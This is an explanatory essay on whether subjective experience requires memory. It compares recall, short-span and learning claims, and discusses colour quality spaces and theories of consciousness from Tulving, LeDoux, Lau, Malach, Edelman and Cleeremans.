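# Is Memory Necessary for Subjective Experience?

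## What does it mean to say that experience needs memory?

Subjective experience is the felt side of mental life, such as the hurt of a burn, the look of a red light or the taste of coffee. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether a creature could have it without memory. Some argue that a moment that leaves no memory was never felt, and others that a brain must learn from the world before it can feel anything. Their opponents think a creature can feel pain even if it has learned nothing beforehand and will remember nothing afterwards.

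On 30 May 1870 the physiologist Ewald Hering told the Imperial Academy of Sciences in Vienna that memory holds the mind together as the attraction of matter holds the body together. Just as a body without that attraction would scatter into atoms, he said, without memory "consciousness would be dissolved into as many fragments as there are moments" (*On Memory*, 1902, the English edition of the lecture). The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux still quotes the remark in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* (2025) to support the view that consciousness depends on memory.

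Hering's sentence is about what joins moments into one mind. A fragment of consciousness is still conscious, so someone who believes that feeling is possible without memory could accept the sentence. Hering also used "memory" broadly, to include a pianist's fingers finding the keys, a muscle growing stronger with use, and even traits that parents pass on to their offspring. Both "experience" and "memory" need to be defined before anyone can say whether one requires the other.

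### Experience and the report of it

When a cook touches a hot pan, her hand jerks back, she says "ouch", and it hurts. The hurting is the subjective experience. There is something it is like for her to be in that state, whereas there is presumably nothing it is like for the pan to be hot. Philosophers also call subjective experience "phenomenal consciousness", and they call its felt qualities "qualia". Examples of qualia are the sharpness of the burn and the particular red of the mark it leaves.

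A cook who burns her hand can stifle an "ouch," but the burn will hurt just as much. Researchers still have to rely on outward signs of experience, and LeDoux ranks verbal report as the best of them. He points out that people can respond verbally or nonverbally to things they are conscious of, but only nonverbally to things they are not conscious of. He thinks a creature can be conscious without language, but that its consciousness is then hard to verify.

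In 1989 the psychologist Endel Tulving rejected what he called the doctrine of concordance, the assumption that what people know, how they behave and what they experience always agree. Schwartz and Cleary (2025), in *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, argue further that one process in the brain may produce the behaviour and another the experience. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, for instance, one process has failed to fetch the word, but the feeling that it is close may come from something else, such as the familiarity of the question.

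People report an experience at least a fraction of a second after it happens, so they must remember something of it to report it. Researchers who rely only on reports will therefore find memory alongside every experience they study, whether or not experience needs memory.

### Kinds of memory

The briefest kind is sensory memory, the large store of what a person has just seen or heard. Anyone who looks at a crowded photograph and then shuts their eyes can notice the image fade within about 250 to 500 milliseconds (Woodman and Polyn, 2026, *Visual memory*). The store for sound seems to last longer, up to ten seconds on some estimates. George Sperling measured the visual store by flashing arrays of letters for 50 milliseconds. People asked to write down a whole array of nine managed three or four. When a tone straight after the flash indicated which row to report, they could give nearly every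 letter in that row, whichever row it was, so almost all nine letters must have been available for a moment. This advantage disappeared when the tone came later. Sperling's subjects had taken in more than they could report, but the letter counts don't show whether they also *experienced* all nine.

Working memory keeps a little information ready for use, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. In vision, it holds about three simple objects. Without rehearsal, its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds (Finley, 2025, *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*).

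Episodic memory stores particular events in one's own past, such as this morning's breakfast, and can last from minutes to a lifetime. Semantic memory can last as long, but it stores facts and meanings. Most people know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris but don't remember when they learned it.

Implicit memory is learning that shows in perception or behaviour without any recall. It includes skills, which can persist for decades. *What Is Memory?* (Thompson, 2005) describes another example, in which people who have recently read the word "trouble" in a list are much more likely than others to complete it when every second letter is missing, even though nobody has asked them to remember anything.

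One kind of memory can fail while others work. Adults cannot recall events from their first years (infantile amnesia), yet they keep the words they learned then. People with anterograde amnesia cannot form lasting memories of new events, but according to the commentary *Memory and Consciousness*, they are still conscious.

Psychologists disagree about where memory begins. Nelson Cowan has suggested that the briefest sensory memory may be only a side effect of perception. Finley counts it as memory because he defines memory as the transmission of information across time, a definition that also gives memory to the immune system and DNA. Such a broad definition makes it easy but nearly pointless to show that experience needs memory, since any process that takes time carries information from its beginning to its end.

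### Tulving's three kinds of consciousness

In 1985 Tulving, who had introduced the distinction between episodic and semantic memory thirteen years earlier, paired kinds of memory with kinds of consciousness.

- *Anoetic* ("not-knowing") consciousness is a tacit awareness of oneself and the world in the present moment. Tulving paired it with procedural memory, the implicit memory behind skills and habits.
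- *Noetic* ("knowing") consciousness is awareness of facts and concepts, and its partner is semantic memory.
- *Autonoetic* ("self-knowing") consciousness is awareness of one's own existence across time, and its partner is episodic memory.

A cyclist has all three at once if she feels her balance, knows the thing under her is a bicycle, and remembers the afternoon her father let go of the saddle.

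The pairing of anoetic consciousness with procedural memory is puzzling because procedural memory is unconscious by definition. LeDoux answers that anoetic states are conscious but lack explicit content, much like gut feelings or the background sense that one's body and thoughts are one's own. Theorists also disagree about where in the brain these states arise. Jaak Panksepp and Marie Vandekerckhove thought that primitive circuits beneath the cortex were enough, while LeDoux thinks that areas of the cortex must represent the activity of those circuits a second time.

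Tulving's best-known statement is that there is no episodic memory without autonoetic awareness, which makes consciousness a requirement for memory rather than the reverse. His patient N.N. had severe deficits in episodic memory and, on Tulving's reading, had lost autonoetic consciousness but kept the other two kinds of consciousness he distinguished. The case therefore gives no reason to think that *all* experience depends on episodic memory.

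Even the link between autonoetic consciousness and episodic memory is disputed. In *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, De Brigard argues that Tulving's definition of autonoetic consciousness shifts. Tulving first says that it distinguishes remembering from imagining, then a few lines later that it is also necessary for imagining one's own future. De Brigard also cites five amnesic patients who gave very thin descriptions of imagined scenes, whether the scenes were set in the future, in the present or at no particular time. Their deficit does not look like the loss of a special sense of personal time.

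### Three claims

It is often unclear how much bold statements about memory and mind are meant to claim. Thompson writes that "without memory there can be no mind", but he has just listed the continuous sensations of waking life among the contents of the memory store, so his conclusion follows from how he defines memory. The same words are used to make at least three separate claims.

According to the **recall claim**, a person experiences a moment only if she stores it, or could store it, and could remember it later. Kok (2026) defends a similar view in *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy*. On his model, information must first enter explicit long-term memory, the part open to conscious access, and experience arises when the brain retrieves it into an active state. He counts it as retrieval whenever a sight or sound reactivates a dormant network. Taken strictly, the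 model has trouble explaining how we experience new things, because a stranger's face would have to enter long-term memory before we could experience seeing it. Kok could reply that the face reactivates a stored structure for faces in general, but then experience would depend on earlier learning, which is a different requirement.

The short-span claim is that a person experiences a moment only if that moment retains some of what has just passed. It grows out of William James's remark that a succession of feelings is not by itself a feeling of succession. Phillips (2018) explains in *Consciousness, Time, and Memory* that to hear the note *re* as following *do*, a listener must still retain *do* in some form, but not as a note sounding now, or she would hear a chord. James called this retention of the just-past "primary memory". Unlike a recollected event, which has left the mind and come back,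 an object of primary memory has never left. This argument covers only experiences of change. To cover all experience, it needs the further premise that all experience involves an awareness of change, which the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy accepted.

**The learning claim** is that experience depends on structure learned from earlier exposure. LeDoux points out that nobody is born knowing about cats, pencils or tuna salad sandwiches, and that people recognise these things only through memories they have formed. "Meaning comes from memory", he writes, and he concludes that *meaningful* conscious experience requires it. Someone who had never met a sandwich would still see something on the plate, with a shape and a colour, so LeDoux's examples support the weaker form of the claim, that learning shapes what an experience is like. The stronger form is that a creature that has learned nothing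 has no experience of any kind.

| Claim | What experience requires | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The person stores the moment, or could, and could later remember it | A felt moment that the person could never have stored |
| Short-span | The moment holds some of what has just passed | A felt moment that holds nothing of what came before |
| Learning, weaker form | Earlier exposure shapes what the experience is like | An experience that feels the same whatever the creature has learned |
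| Learning, stronger form | Without earlier exposure there is no experience | A felt moment in a creature that has learned nothing |

One case is enough to distinguish the claims. A woman sits in a dark room and a red light flashes for a tenth of a second. She startles, but the flash never enters her lasting memory, and no hint will ever help her recall it.

On the recall claim, whether she experienced the flash depends on what "could" means. If a drug had made storage impossible, she felt nothing, however violently she jumped. If she would have stored the flash had she paid a little more attention, a lenient defender can allow that she felt it. Her forgetting is irrelevant to the short-span and learning claims. The short-span claim requires that the flash, while it lasted, came with some trace of the darkness before it. Her flash meets the learning claim's requirement because she is an adult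 who has seen red thousands of times.

Changing the details changes which requirements the flash meets. If a hypothetical newborn, on whom no earlier exposure has left any mark, sees the flash and remembers it for life, the flash meets the recall requirement but fails the learning one. If the adult remembers the flash for years, but each instant of it reached her with no trace of the instant before, only the short-span requirement fails. Since each requirement can fail while the other two hold, evidence against one is not automatically evidence against the rest. The three may still be linked in real brains. In the standard model, information passes from sensory memory through working memory into long-term memory, though Woodman and Polyn mention evidence that some of it can influence long-term memory without passing through working memory.

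### Causes, parts and histories

The word "needs" is also ambiguous. A loaf of bread needs an oven as a cause, and once baked it no longer needs the oven. It needs flour because flour is part of what the loaf is.

Memory might be a cause of experience or a part of it. Years of tasting may tune a wine taster's brain so that a particular red now tastes of cherries and leather to him. If his past tastings are only a cause, a surgeon who could wire another brain the same way would give its owner the same taste without any past tastings. When someone hears *do* and then *re*, the retained *do* is a better candidate for a part of the experience, because without it the listener would no longer hear one note following another.

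Even if memory is part of experience, a theorist must still decide whether this requires earlier experiences that really happened or only a structure that exists now. Phillips finds philosophers of time divided on this question. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, held that nobody can experience a succession without having had the earlier experiences in it. To experience *do* followed by *re*, a listener must really have seemed to hear *do*, even if the sounds were hallucinated. Geoffrey Lee, Michael Tye and Rick Grush disagree, holding that a single brief episode is enough if it represents *do* followed by *re*. Lee allows that such an episode could represent events that no earlier experience had presented.

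Suppose a freak accident assembles a brain this second that matches, down to the last connection, the brain of someone who has just heard *do* and is now hearing *re*. On Lee's view, the new brain could hear *re* as following *do*, but on Husserl's view it could not, because it never heard *do*. Phillips considers a looser formula, on which the experience of time involves memory "or apparent memory". The new brain could satisfy this formula, but only because the formula no longer requires it to have a past.

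The learning claim divides in the same way. A theorist may require exposure itself or only the structure that exposure normally leaves behind. The accidental brain has the structure without the exposure, and so does a newborn, to whatever extent its genes have wired its visual system before any light arrives. If either of them feels anything, exposure isn't necessary for experience, though stored structure still might be. Hering and Finley, who both stretch the word "memory" to cover inheritance, could say that the newborn already has a memory. But in the sense that matters for the learning claim, it has none until it has been exposed to something, in the womb or after birth.

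## Does what red looks like depend on stored comparisons with other colours?

The weaker form of the learning claim is easy to believe about wine or sandwiches, but harder to believe about a plain patch of red, which we seem to see just by opening our eyes. In 2022 Hakwan Lau, Matthias Michel, Joseph LeDoux and Stephen Fleming argued that even how red looks depends on memory. On their "higher-order mnemonic" account, a patch looks the way it does because the brain has learned how seeing it compares with every other experience it can have.

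### From comparisons to a map

Lau and colleagues start from the idea that a complete and precise list of comparisons between red and other colours would leave out nothing about what red looks like. The list would include, for example, that red is a bit like orange and pink, and more like purple than like blue. Someone describing red to a person who has never seen it soon falls back on such comparisons, though most people feel that they leave out the redness itself.

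The list needs a measure of similarity that doesn't rest on how colours feel, or the account would be circular. Lau and colleagues count two colours as similar to the extent that people fail to tell them apart. Scarlet and crimson are close because observers often confuse them, and blue is far from both. Measuring the distance between every pair of colours this way gives a map, or quality space, and a colour's place on it determines what seeing that colour is like. The full map also includes sounds, smells and touches. Lau and colleagues suggest that a particular face may be more like a clap of thunder than like a stroke on the back of the hand, and that this is part of why the face looks troubled.

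Lau and colleagues locate such a map in the wiring of the sensory cortex, and nobody consults it deliberately. The coding there is sparse, meaning that a simple stimulus excites only a few neurons, so the location of the activity identifies the stimulus. It is also smooth, meaning that similar stimuli excite overlapping groups of neurons. Suppose that scarlet excites neurons 1 to 10, crimson 4 to 13 and blue 40 to 49. Scarlet shares seven neurons with crimson and none with blue, so a scientist who knew the wiring could work out which two colours look alike without seeing any of them. A mantis shrimp's visual system, by contrast, registers each colour as simply present or absent, and for the shrimp red is no closer to purple than to green.

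Lau and colleagues argue that activity in the sensory cortex is not enough for experience, because it also occurs when people report seeing nothing. They therefore add a monitoring mechanism, mainly in the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, which sorts sensory signals by whether they come from the outside world, come from imagination or are only noise. This sorting determines whether a person sees red at all. They propose that the same mechanism holds the layout of the map of similarities among colours, because the prefrontal cortex can direct attention to particular sensory neurons and so must carry some information about what those neurons represent. It could do this much as a computer program stores the address of a file without storing the file. They class this information as implicit memory, similar to a skill, since people use it without effort and cannot put it into words.

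The map reflects a brain's own ability to tell stimuli apart, which develops as the brain adapts to its surroundings and keeps changing throughout life. Lau and colleagues therefore infer that a grasp of the map "probably depends upon learning".

Their evidence that the prefrontal cortex holds such maps is thin. In one experiment, people imagined moving from one mixture of two odours to another, and activity in the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex showed a hexagonal pattern like the one that tracks an animal's position in a room. But the participants had already trained on the odour space. Even Fleming, who helped to devise the account, cautions with Shea in *Quality space computations for consciousness* (2024) that patterns like this may reflect the demands of the navigation task rather than how the stimuli seem to people.

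### What training would do to scarlet

In an invented example of what the account implies, an observer sees a scarlet patch beside a crimson one and has to say which is scarlet. She is right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When either colour appears beside blue, she is right 98% of the time.

Psychologists turn such scores into distances with a simple model. Each patch produces a signal in the observer, and the signal varies a little from one viewing to the next. On average, scarlet's signal is higher than crimson's by an amount written *d′* ("d-prime"), in units of the standard deviation of that variation. She chooses the patch with the higher signal, and makes a mistake whenever chance variation reverses the order. The difference between two such signals has a standard deviation of √2, so

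proportion correct = Φ(*d′*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its centre. A score of 76% corresponds to an *x* of 0.71, and multiplying by √2 gives a *d′* of about 1.0. The observer then practises on scarlet and crimson until she scores 92%, while her scores against blue stay the same.

| Pair | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
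| Scarlet and crimson | 76% correct, *d′* ≈ 1.0 | 92% correct, *d′* ≈ 2.0 |
| Scarlet and blue | 98% correct, *d′* ≈ 2.9 | 98% correct, *d′* ≈ 2.9 |
| Crimson and blue | 98% correct, *d′* ≈ 2.9 | 98% correct, *d′* ≈ 2.9 |

Scarlet used to be nearly three times as far from blue as from crimson, and now it is only about one and a half times as far. If its place on the map determines how it looks, scarlet should now look less like crimson, even when it is the only colour in view and even though the light from the patch has not changed. The three distances don't show which colour moved. Scarlet may have shifted towards orange, or crimson towards purple, and the observer's scores against orange and purple would help show which.

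The formula doesn't work for very different colours. Most people would score 100% at telling red from green or red from blue, and no finite *d′* corresponds to a perfect score. A map of all the colours therefore has to be built from comparisons between similar colours, or from some other kind of judgement.

A more serious doubt is that the observer might only have become better at the test, without scarlet looking any different. The philosopher David Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, describes work by Diana Raffman in which people judged two slightly different colours to be identical, yet registered the difference when they matched colours. If people can discriminate more finely than they consciously see, some of the rise from 76% to 92% could happen without any change in what they consciously see.

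Some training does seem to change how things look. Fleming and Shea describe an experiment by Song and colleagues, who used a training procedure meant to strengthen the connections between neurons that respond to two points in the visual field. Afterwards, people also perceived the distance between other, untrained points differently. This result is about space rather than colour, but the account needs evidence of this kind, which concerns how things look and not only how well people do on a test.

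### What explicit memory adds

Lau and colleagues think that implicit memory of the map may be enough for experiencing a plain colour. Everyday experiences, like recognising a sandwich, also draw on explicit memory, which people can consciously recall. A person who walks into a restaurant expects menus, tables and the smell of food, and these stored expectations are part of how she experiences the room.

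Emotions depend on explicit memory even more. A sign of danger can make someone's heart race and her body freeze, but in the account that LeDoux has long defended, she feels fear only when her prefrontal cortex combines what she perceives and the state of her body with stored knowledge about danger and about herself. If this is right, two people with the same racing heart could feel quite different things because they have learned different things about danger.

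Remembering also draws on the senses. People who remember a bad meal usually recall a particular dish and its taste, not just the category "bad food". Lau and colleagues speculate that the brain replays memories in sensory detail because the map shows how similar things are, which helps people generalise more strongly to things that are more alike. Someone who gets food poisoning from chicken at home may lose her appetite for the chicken dish at her favourite restaurant, although nothing bad has happened to her there.

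### Clark's map and Rosenthal's map

The idea that a quality such as red is defined by its place among other qualities is older than the claim that experiencing it depends on memory. Rosenthal finds the idea in Wilfrid Sellars and W. V. Quine, and he and Austen Clark have developed it in detail since the early 1990s.

Clark builds his map from judgements of relative similarity. A person looks at three colour chips and says whether the first is more like the second or the third. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) points out that this comparison can itself be part of the experience, because the viewer *sees* one pair as more alike than the other. With enough of these judgements, a statistical method called multidimensional scaling can find the arrangement of colours that fits them best.

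Rosenthal thinks that such similarity judgements are too unreliable to build on. He points out that orange is plainly more like red than green, but it is unclear whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. He starts instead from just noticeable differences. Two colours differ by one such step if a person can tell them apart but could not if they were physically any closer. The distance between two colours is the number of steps from one to the other. Building a whole map this way would take far too long in practice, and Rosenthal accepts multidimensional scaling as a shortcut. But using just noticeable differences has a clear advantage for studying animals, which can learn to respond differently to two stimuli but cannot say which of three is the odd one out.

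In Clark's map, as Rosenthal reads it, a colour's similarity to every other colour defines its quality, so training that moves scarlet and crimson apart alters the relations that define them and perhaps every other colour. Rosenthal calls this holism unfounded. In his map, only a quality's nearest neighbours define it, so blue would stay the same.

Neither version requires memory. Rosenthal defines a person's map by what she can tell apart when tested, however she acquired the ability. The brain that a freak accident assembled a second ago would have a full set of colour qualities as long as it could discriminate colours. Rosenthal has a separate theory of what makes a quality conscious, which appeals to thoughts about one's own mental states. Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, describe the two theories as independent but complementary. Lau and colleagues add the claim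 that a brain must have learned its map.

Whether a stored map is needed depends on how much of it is part of a single experience. Fleming and Shea distinguish two possibilities. In the first, experience is like a thermometer. The mercury can stand at many levels, but a reading of 20 degrees does not represent the other temperatures. A person would experience only the relations between colours she is actually seeing, so the look of a lone scarlet patch would involve no comparisons with unseen colours. In the second, experience is like the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen. If a distant part of the map were missing, the dot would represent something different.

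Lau and colleagues' account needs the second possibility. Lau has argued elsewhere that a creature that could only ever experience one flash of light would not experience it as having any particular colour. This claim is about what the creature could experience rather than what it has experienced. A creature wired for a thousand colours that had so far seen only one flash would still have the whole map. The thought experiment therefore supports the idea that a colour's look depends on a structure, but it doesn't show that the structure must come from the past.

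Fleming and Shea also find a problem within the account. For Lau, the feel of an experience lies in the similarities between the prefrontal "addresses", not between the sensory patterns they point to. If the whole map shapes every experience, the prefrontal cortex must reproduce the map's whole structure, which is a demanding requirement. Theories in which the sensory cortex keeps the map and the prefrontal cortex merely marks some signals as reliable avoid this problem.

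### The inverted spectrum

Suppose Ben sorts, matches and confuses colours exactly as Ann does, but tomatoes look to him the way grass looks to her. If this is possible, a complete list of the comparisons they share does not capture what red looks like, and remembering the list could not explain it either.

The usual reply is that human colour space is too asymmetric for the swap to go unnoticed. Hues form a ring, and if colours differed only in hue, rotating or flipping the ring would leave the distances between them unchanged. But *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) describes the full space, including brightness and saturation, as an asymmetric cone. For instance, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so a person who had the two swapped would call the most vivid yellow dark, and everyone would notice.

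Genji Kawakita and colleagues tested this in *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025). They collected judgements of how similar colours look, and used a computer to align the resulting maps from two groups of people without labels showing which colour was which. The maps of people with typical colour vision lined up correctly, with one group's red matching the other's red. The maps of typical and colour-blind people did not line up. If the relations between colours determine how they look, this makes a hidden swap of red and green very unlikely among people with typical vision.

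A defender of the objection can move to an imaginary creature whose colour space is perfectly symmetrical. Rosenthal answers that the qualities on the two sides of such a space would count as identical. This is hard to accept if the creature can tell a colour on one side from its counterpart on the other when it sees them next to each other. A better reply may be that the creature has two distinct qualities, but there is no fact about which of them matches which quality in another creature of the same kind.

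Even if the map of similarities between colours is lopsided, another being might have a set of feels unlike any of ours, arranged in exactly the same pattern. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) quotes David Chalmers, who draws on the philosopher Moritz Schlick, for the idea that people can communicate the form of experience even if they cannot communicate its intrinsic quality. No similarity experiment could rule out such a being, because these experiments measure only form. Structuralism is the view that relations make an experience what it is, and Niccolò Negro (2025) argues against it in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*.

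The weaker claim about learning can be true even if structuralism is false. If red's relations to other colours are only part of what red is like, changing those relations through learning still changes what red is like. But the stronger idea, that the look of red consists entirely of remembered comparisons, would be false.

### A map without a memory of the map

Rafael Malach, a neuroscientist, agrees that relations give an experience its character, but thinks the brain doesn't need a second copy of them in the prefrontal cortex. Malach (2021), in *Local neuronal relational structures underlying the contents of human conscious experience*, uses faces as his main example. A face-selective neuron in the visual cortex responds to nearly every face, but more strongly to some than to others, so each face produces its own pattern across the group, which he compares to a bar code. On his account,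 a face looks the way it does because its pattern is similar to some patterns and different from others. The dense connections between neighbouring neurons probably maintain these relations. For someone to see the face consciously, the neurons must also excite one another in a burst lasting several hundred milliseconds.

There is good evidence for the first part of this claim. Davidesco and colleagues recorded from electrodes in patients' brains while the patients looked at faces, and asked people to place printed photographs closer together the more alike the faces looked. The distances between neural patterns in face-selective areas correlated with the distances between photographs, but those in early visual cortex did not. Malach also reports that when people looked at a picture for a second and a half, activity in the relevant neurons fell by about 80%, while the pattern and its distances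 from other patterns stayed stable. The picture keeps looking the same, which fits the idea that the pattern matters more than the amount of activity.

These findings show where a map is, but not that nothing else in the brain has to use it. Malach argues for that in *The role of Prefrontal cortex in conscious perception*, using evidence from brain damage and electrical stimulation. Damage to face areas can leave people unable to perceive faces, and damage to a motion area can leave them unable to see motion, but he finds no consistent loss of vision after prefrontal damage. Stimulating a face area distorts the faces a patient sees, while stimulating prefrontal sites rarely changes perception. He adds that when people sorted pictures quickly, activity in a prefrontal region involved in introspection dropped below its resting level, although they saw the pictures perfectly well.

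The introspection result is weak evidence against Lau and colleagues, because the monitoring they propose is automatic and need not use the areas that people use to reflect on themselves. The evidence from prefrontal damage is a bigger problem for them. Lau and others have replied elsewhere that prefrontal functions may be spread too widely for one injury to abolish them, but Malach answers that a small frontal injury can abolish speech.

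Lau and colleagues also argue that a map in the sensory cortex would not explain why people know, at once and without effort, what their experiences are like. The strength of this argument depends on whether *knowing* what red is like is part of seeing red. A person could see red vividly but have no information ready about how it compares with turquoise until somebody asked.

Recent evidence has not settled the matter. For a test of two other theories of consciousness, published in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at clearly visible pictures. It found information about what they saw in the lower part of the frontal cortex as well as in visual areas, but the prefrontal cortex carried some features of the pictures poorly. This poses a problem for a theory that puts a full copy of experience in the prefrontal cortex. Lau and colleagues could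 say that addresses are enough, but they would then have to show that the addresses preserve the fine distinctions people see.

Other relational accounts do not use stored comparisons. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026), a statement of integrated information theory, also holds that "All quality is structure". But it analyses relations between parts of the present experience, such as the position of one word beside another on a page, and looks for matching causal relations in the brain.

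If Malach is right, the higher-order part of the mnemonic account is wrong, but the learning part may still be right. The local connections he describes also store information. Exposure to faces or colours could shape them, and he lists the effect of experience on their layout as an open question.

### Could the layout be innate?

Inheritance sets part of the map of how colours differ from one another. A mantis shrimp inherits its unusual colour system rather than acquiring it by living among unusual colours. People born red-green colour-blind have a different map from other people in the same surroundings because their eyes contain different light-sensitive pigments, and seeing more red and green objects will not give them the missing differences.

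Learning can also build such a layout. Grossman and colleagues, whose work Malach describes, compared face-selective areas in human brains with an artificial neural network trained on a huge number of labelled faces. The distances between faces in the network's middle layers correlated with the distances in the human brain. This doesn't show that our own layout was learned, since evolution might have produced it another way.

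Lau and colleagues cite classic studies in which early experience altered the wiring of animals' sensory systems, and evidence that this wiring stays adjustable in adults. But experience can tune a layout that was there from the start, so these results cannot show that a brain without exposure would have no layout. Showing that would take cases in which early exposure was missing or the stimulus was entirely new. The same question arises separately for the prefrontal "addresses", where there is less evidence. If a newborn already has them, calling them a memory would stretch the word as far as Hering did.

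The clearest sign that past exposure affects how a colour looks is that a grey picture of a banana tends to look slightly yellow, an effect Rosenthal mentions as a complication for his own method. People are unlikely to inherit the knowledge that bananas are yellow, so the tinge must come from having seen them. The effect changes which colour the banana appears to be, but not how the colours relate to one another.

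## Does a brain have to learn to be conscious?

Learning can change what an experience is like, as with the yellow tinge on a grey banana. *Learning to be conscious* (Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, 2019) gives another example. Practised readers who count the letter F in a passage tend to miss the ones in "of", because the word is so familiar that they no longer notice it. The paper then makes the "more radical" suggestion that a brain that had learned nothing would have no experience at all.

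This is the stronger form of the learning claim. The biologist Gerald Edelman had proposed a theory that implied much the same thing thirty years earlier.

### Edelman's remembered present

Edelman (1989), in *The Remembered Present*, set out a theory of primary consciousness, which is awareness of the present scene without language or any thought of one's past and future. The theory starts with perceptual categorisation, where the brain sorts incoming signals into groups and so responds differently to, for example, moving and still shadows. Edelman thought that brains do this unconsciously and that even a machine could do it.

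Evolutionarily old systems in and around the brainstem signal what is good or bad for the body. Edelman called these signals "value". The cortex links the categories it has formed to the value signals that came with them, and stores these links as "value-category memory". If moving shadows have often come with a fright, for example, this memory links the two.

The theory also requires dense two-way connections between the areas that hold this memory and the areas that categorise the present. Edelman called the signalling along them re-entry. Unlike ordinary feedback, in which a signal travels back round a loop to correct an error, re-entry involves many signals travelling in both directions at once, with no set error to correct. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Closer To Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry*, summarises the theory as saying that primary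 consciousness arose when re-entry linked current categorisation to a memory that depends on value.

A small mammal at the edge of a field might see a shadow, hear a rustle and smell a fox. *The Interaction Of Perceptual Categorisation and Value-Category Memory Through Systemic Functional Linguistics* (2019) reproduces a 1992 passage in which Edelman says that an animal without the two-way connections could still categorise such things, and even build up a value-category memory, but could not link them into one scene. In an interview for Web of Stories, he guessed that the connections appeared 225 to 250 million years ago, and said that they let animals make an enormous number of discriminations.

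In Edelman's theory, evolution supplies the connections and the value signals, but the animal's own experience fills the memory. An animal born with the whole circuit and an empty memory would have nothing to link the present to, so it would have no primary consciousness. Unlike Kok's model, the theory does not require a stranger's face to be in memory before anyone can see it, because a new categorisation is linked to existing memory first and becomes part of it afterwards. The very first categorisation, however, has no existing memory to be linked to.

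Memory may not be empty at birth. Newborn babies grimace at bitter tastes, which suggests that evolution can supply a category with a value already attached. If the circuit could work with only a few such category-value pairs, Edelman's theory would allow experience before any learning.

### Cleeremans's two networks

The psychologist Axel Cleeremans argues that consciousness requires a different kind of learning, in which the brain learns about itself. Cleeremans (2011) begins with a thermostat, which responds to temperature but doesn't know that it does, or care whether the room is hot or cold. Giving it a voice to announce the temperature would only add another process. He thinks it would come somewhat closer to consciousness if it had learned to prefer some temperatures to others.

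His "radical plasticity thesis" (plasticity is the brain's capacity to change with use) is that experience occurs "if and only if" a system has learned about its own representations in a way that means they have acquired value for it. A representation here is a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as the activity in a person's brain when they see a 9.

Cleeremans illustrates learning about one's own representations with a pair of small artificial neural networks. The "first-order" network reads digits. It has seven input units, one for each bar of a digit on a digital watch, and ten output units, one for each possible answer. The pattern of activity in 100 "hidden" units between them comes to represent the digit. Training adjusts the connections until the answers are right.

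However well it performs, this network cannot monitor itself. If an experimenter left the inputs blank and switched on the hidden pattern for 9, the network would output "9" just as it does when shown a 9, so it could not distinguish a hallucination from a perception. Cleeremans, borrowing a phrase from Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, describes the knowledge as being in the network but not *for* it.

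The "second-order" network takes the digit reader's 100 hidden units as its input. It has 100 hidden units of its own and two outputs, a high bet and a low bet. It should bet high when the digit reader is right and low otherwise. Cleeremans trained the two networks together for 200 rounds and averaged the results of ten such pairs. The digit reader improved steadily from chance (10% correct) to 100%. The betting network started well, fell to chance (50%) around round 40, and then improved alongside the digit reader.

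Cleeremans compares round 40 to unconscious knowledge, because by then the digit reader is well above chance but the bets don't reflect it. He compares the later rounds, when good answers and good bets go together, to conscious knowledge.

The U-shaped curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network could produce it without ever telling a good answer from a bad one. If the digit reader is right on a share *p* of trials, a network that always bets low will win 1 − *p* of its bets, and one that always bets high will win *p*. A network that bet low on everything until *p* reached a half, and high on everything afterwards, would trace the same U, winning 90% of its bets at the start, 50% in the middle and 100% at the end. Cleeremans also ran a version whose betting network learned a million times more slowly, and it still produced a U, though a shallower one. Showing that the network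 had learned something about individual answers would require comparing its bets on right and wrong answers from the same round.

Later simulations by Pasquali and colleagues are closer to the human evidence. They reproduced how people bet on their own answers in three tasks, including one with blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they cannot see. But these bets are a form of report, so the simulations model what people report, not necessarily what they experience. Cleeremans doesn't claim that his networks feel anything. He says no artificial system of the time could, because it would have to learn about its representations by itself, over its own development, and care about what happens to it.

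By 2019 the theory had a new name, the Self-Organizing Metarepresentational Account, and gave other people a larger role. Cleeremans and colleagues now describe three kinds of learning. First, the brain learns to predict its own activity, for example that a region involved in planning movement becomes active before the region that drives the muscles. In the 2011 version, this learning produces the feeling of intending to move. Second, the brain learns what its actions do to the world. Third, it learns to predict other people by modelling their hidden states, which gives it a model of what an agent is that it can apply to itself.

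Cleeremans and colleagues admit there is "scant" evidence that the brain learns about itself. They also predict that experience depends on living in a rich enough social environment. This is awkward because it would make experience doubtful in an octopus that hatches alone and never meets its parents. They leave open which animals have experiences.

### From learned categories to no experience

LeDoux, who concludes only that *meaningful* experience requires memory, has a similar starting point. He cites the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who thought that stored experience lets people draw "unconscious conclusions" about what is in front of them, and the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who thought that people make sense of the world through organised structures of memory called schemas. An argument from learned categories to the stronger claim needs further premises:

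1. A brain learns all its perceptual categories from exposure.
2. So a brain that has had no exposure has no perceptual categories.
3. To experience anything is to experience it as belonging to some category.
4. So a brain that has had no exposure has no experience.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premise that every experience comes under a category is doubtful. LeDoux doesn't assert it, and anoetic states, which lack explicit content, count against it. Their link with procedural memory suggests, however, that these states might still need some other kind of learning.

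Cleeremans gives a reason to accept the premise. Seeing a patch of red, he says, might remind you of the dress your date wore to the prom twenty years ago, or make you vaguely anxious. He thinks that what it feels like to see the patch consists entirely of its emotional value and the associations you have learned, so without them seeing it would not feel like anything.

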